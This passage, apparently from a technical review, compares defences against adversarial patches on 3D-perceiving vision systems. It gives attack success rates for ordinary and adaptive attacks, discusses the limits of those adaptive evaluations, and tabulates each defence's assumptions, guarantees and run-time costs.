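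Yang and colleagues tested several defences against ordinary and adaptive attacks, using scanned objects with an adversarial patch. The ordinary attack in the table is a version of MeshAdv that changes only the patch's colours. Among the defences, SAC and PatchZero find and remove the patch, and DIFFender repairs the image with a diffusion model.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Ordinary attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
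|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.17% | 96.19% | 100% |
| DIFFender | 80.20% | 61.40% | 45.08% |
| SAC | 88.00% | 10.49% | 57.01% |
| PatchZero | 88.00% | 7.53% | 80.65% |
| DOA | 87.33% | 7.30% | 59.75% |
| REIN-EAD | 88.93% | 4.34% | 28.96% |

PatchZero does almost as well as REIN-EAD against the ordinary attack but falls behind when the attacker adapts. REIN-EAD held up best, but adapting still raised the attack's success rate more than sixfold. Against DIFFender, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the true success rate must be at least 61.40%. The adaptive search was evidently too weak in that case, and it may have been too weak in others.

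The adaptive attacks on REIN-EAD were also limited. In the main one, the researchers optimised the patch for random camera movements instead of the movements the policy would choose. On faces, they separately attacked the perception network's summary and tried to make the policy keep the camera still. None of these beat the ordinary attack using the glasses. The numbers are small (7.37% is 7 cases out of 95), but a better-informed attacker should do at least as well as the ordinary one.

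The most direct attack would follow the gradient through every view and movement. This takes nearly 90 gigabytes of graphics memory for just four steps. Yang and colleagues recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which let them run the attack on the four-step EAD but not on the 16-step REIN-EAD. The reported rates are therefore lower limits on what an informed attacker could achieve.

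Xu and colleagues' encoder defence for robots and Zeng and colleagues' re-rendering also need to be tested against attacks designed to evade them. Point filters stop nearly all of the older attacks, but attacks that avoid stray points get past them.

### What each defence assumes and costs

The next table compares the four approaches. "None" under guarantee means that the evidence consists only of attacks the researchers tried.

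| Defence | Assumption about the attacker | Guarantee | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial light | Changes the light on familiar kinds of object | None | None |
| Viewpoint-invariant training | Changes only the viewpoint, within the range used in training | None | None |
| Randomised smoothing | Changes only the chosen parameters, by less than the certified radius | The answer stays the same, with a stated confidence | Dozens to thousands of classifications, plus a 3D model for camera motion |
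| REIN-EAD | Places a pattern that leaves useful parts of the object visible | None | Up to 16 views and the time to move the camera |

Yang and colleagues report 11.51 milliseconds of computing time for REIN-EAD on faces. They give the same figure for the four-step version, so it probably covers a single view. Sixteen views would then take about 184 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to turn the camera. A car at 30 mph travels 2.5 metres in 184 milliseconds. This delay matters less for a robot arm beside a table than for a car approaching a junction. A moving car gets new views of a parked vehicle as it drives, but it can't choose them freely.

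Some of these defences work better together. Smoothing guarantees a useful range only if the classifier copes with the random changes, and adversarial training can help it do so. With 10 degrees of noise, raising $p_A$ from 0.6 to 0.9 widens the guaranteed range from 2.5 to 12.8 degrees. Sensor fusion adds a separate obstacle, since an attacker who can fool the camera may still have to fool the LiDAR.
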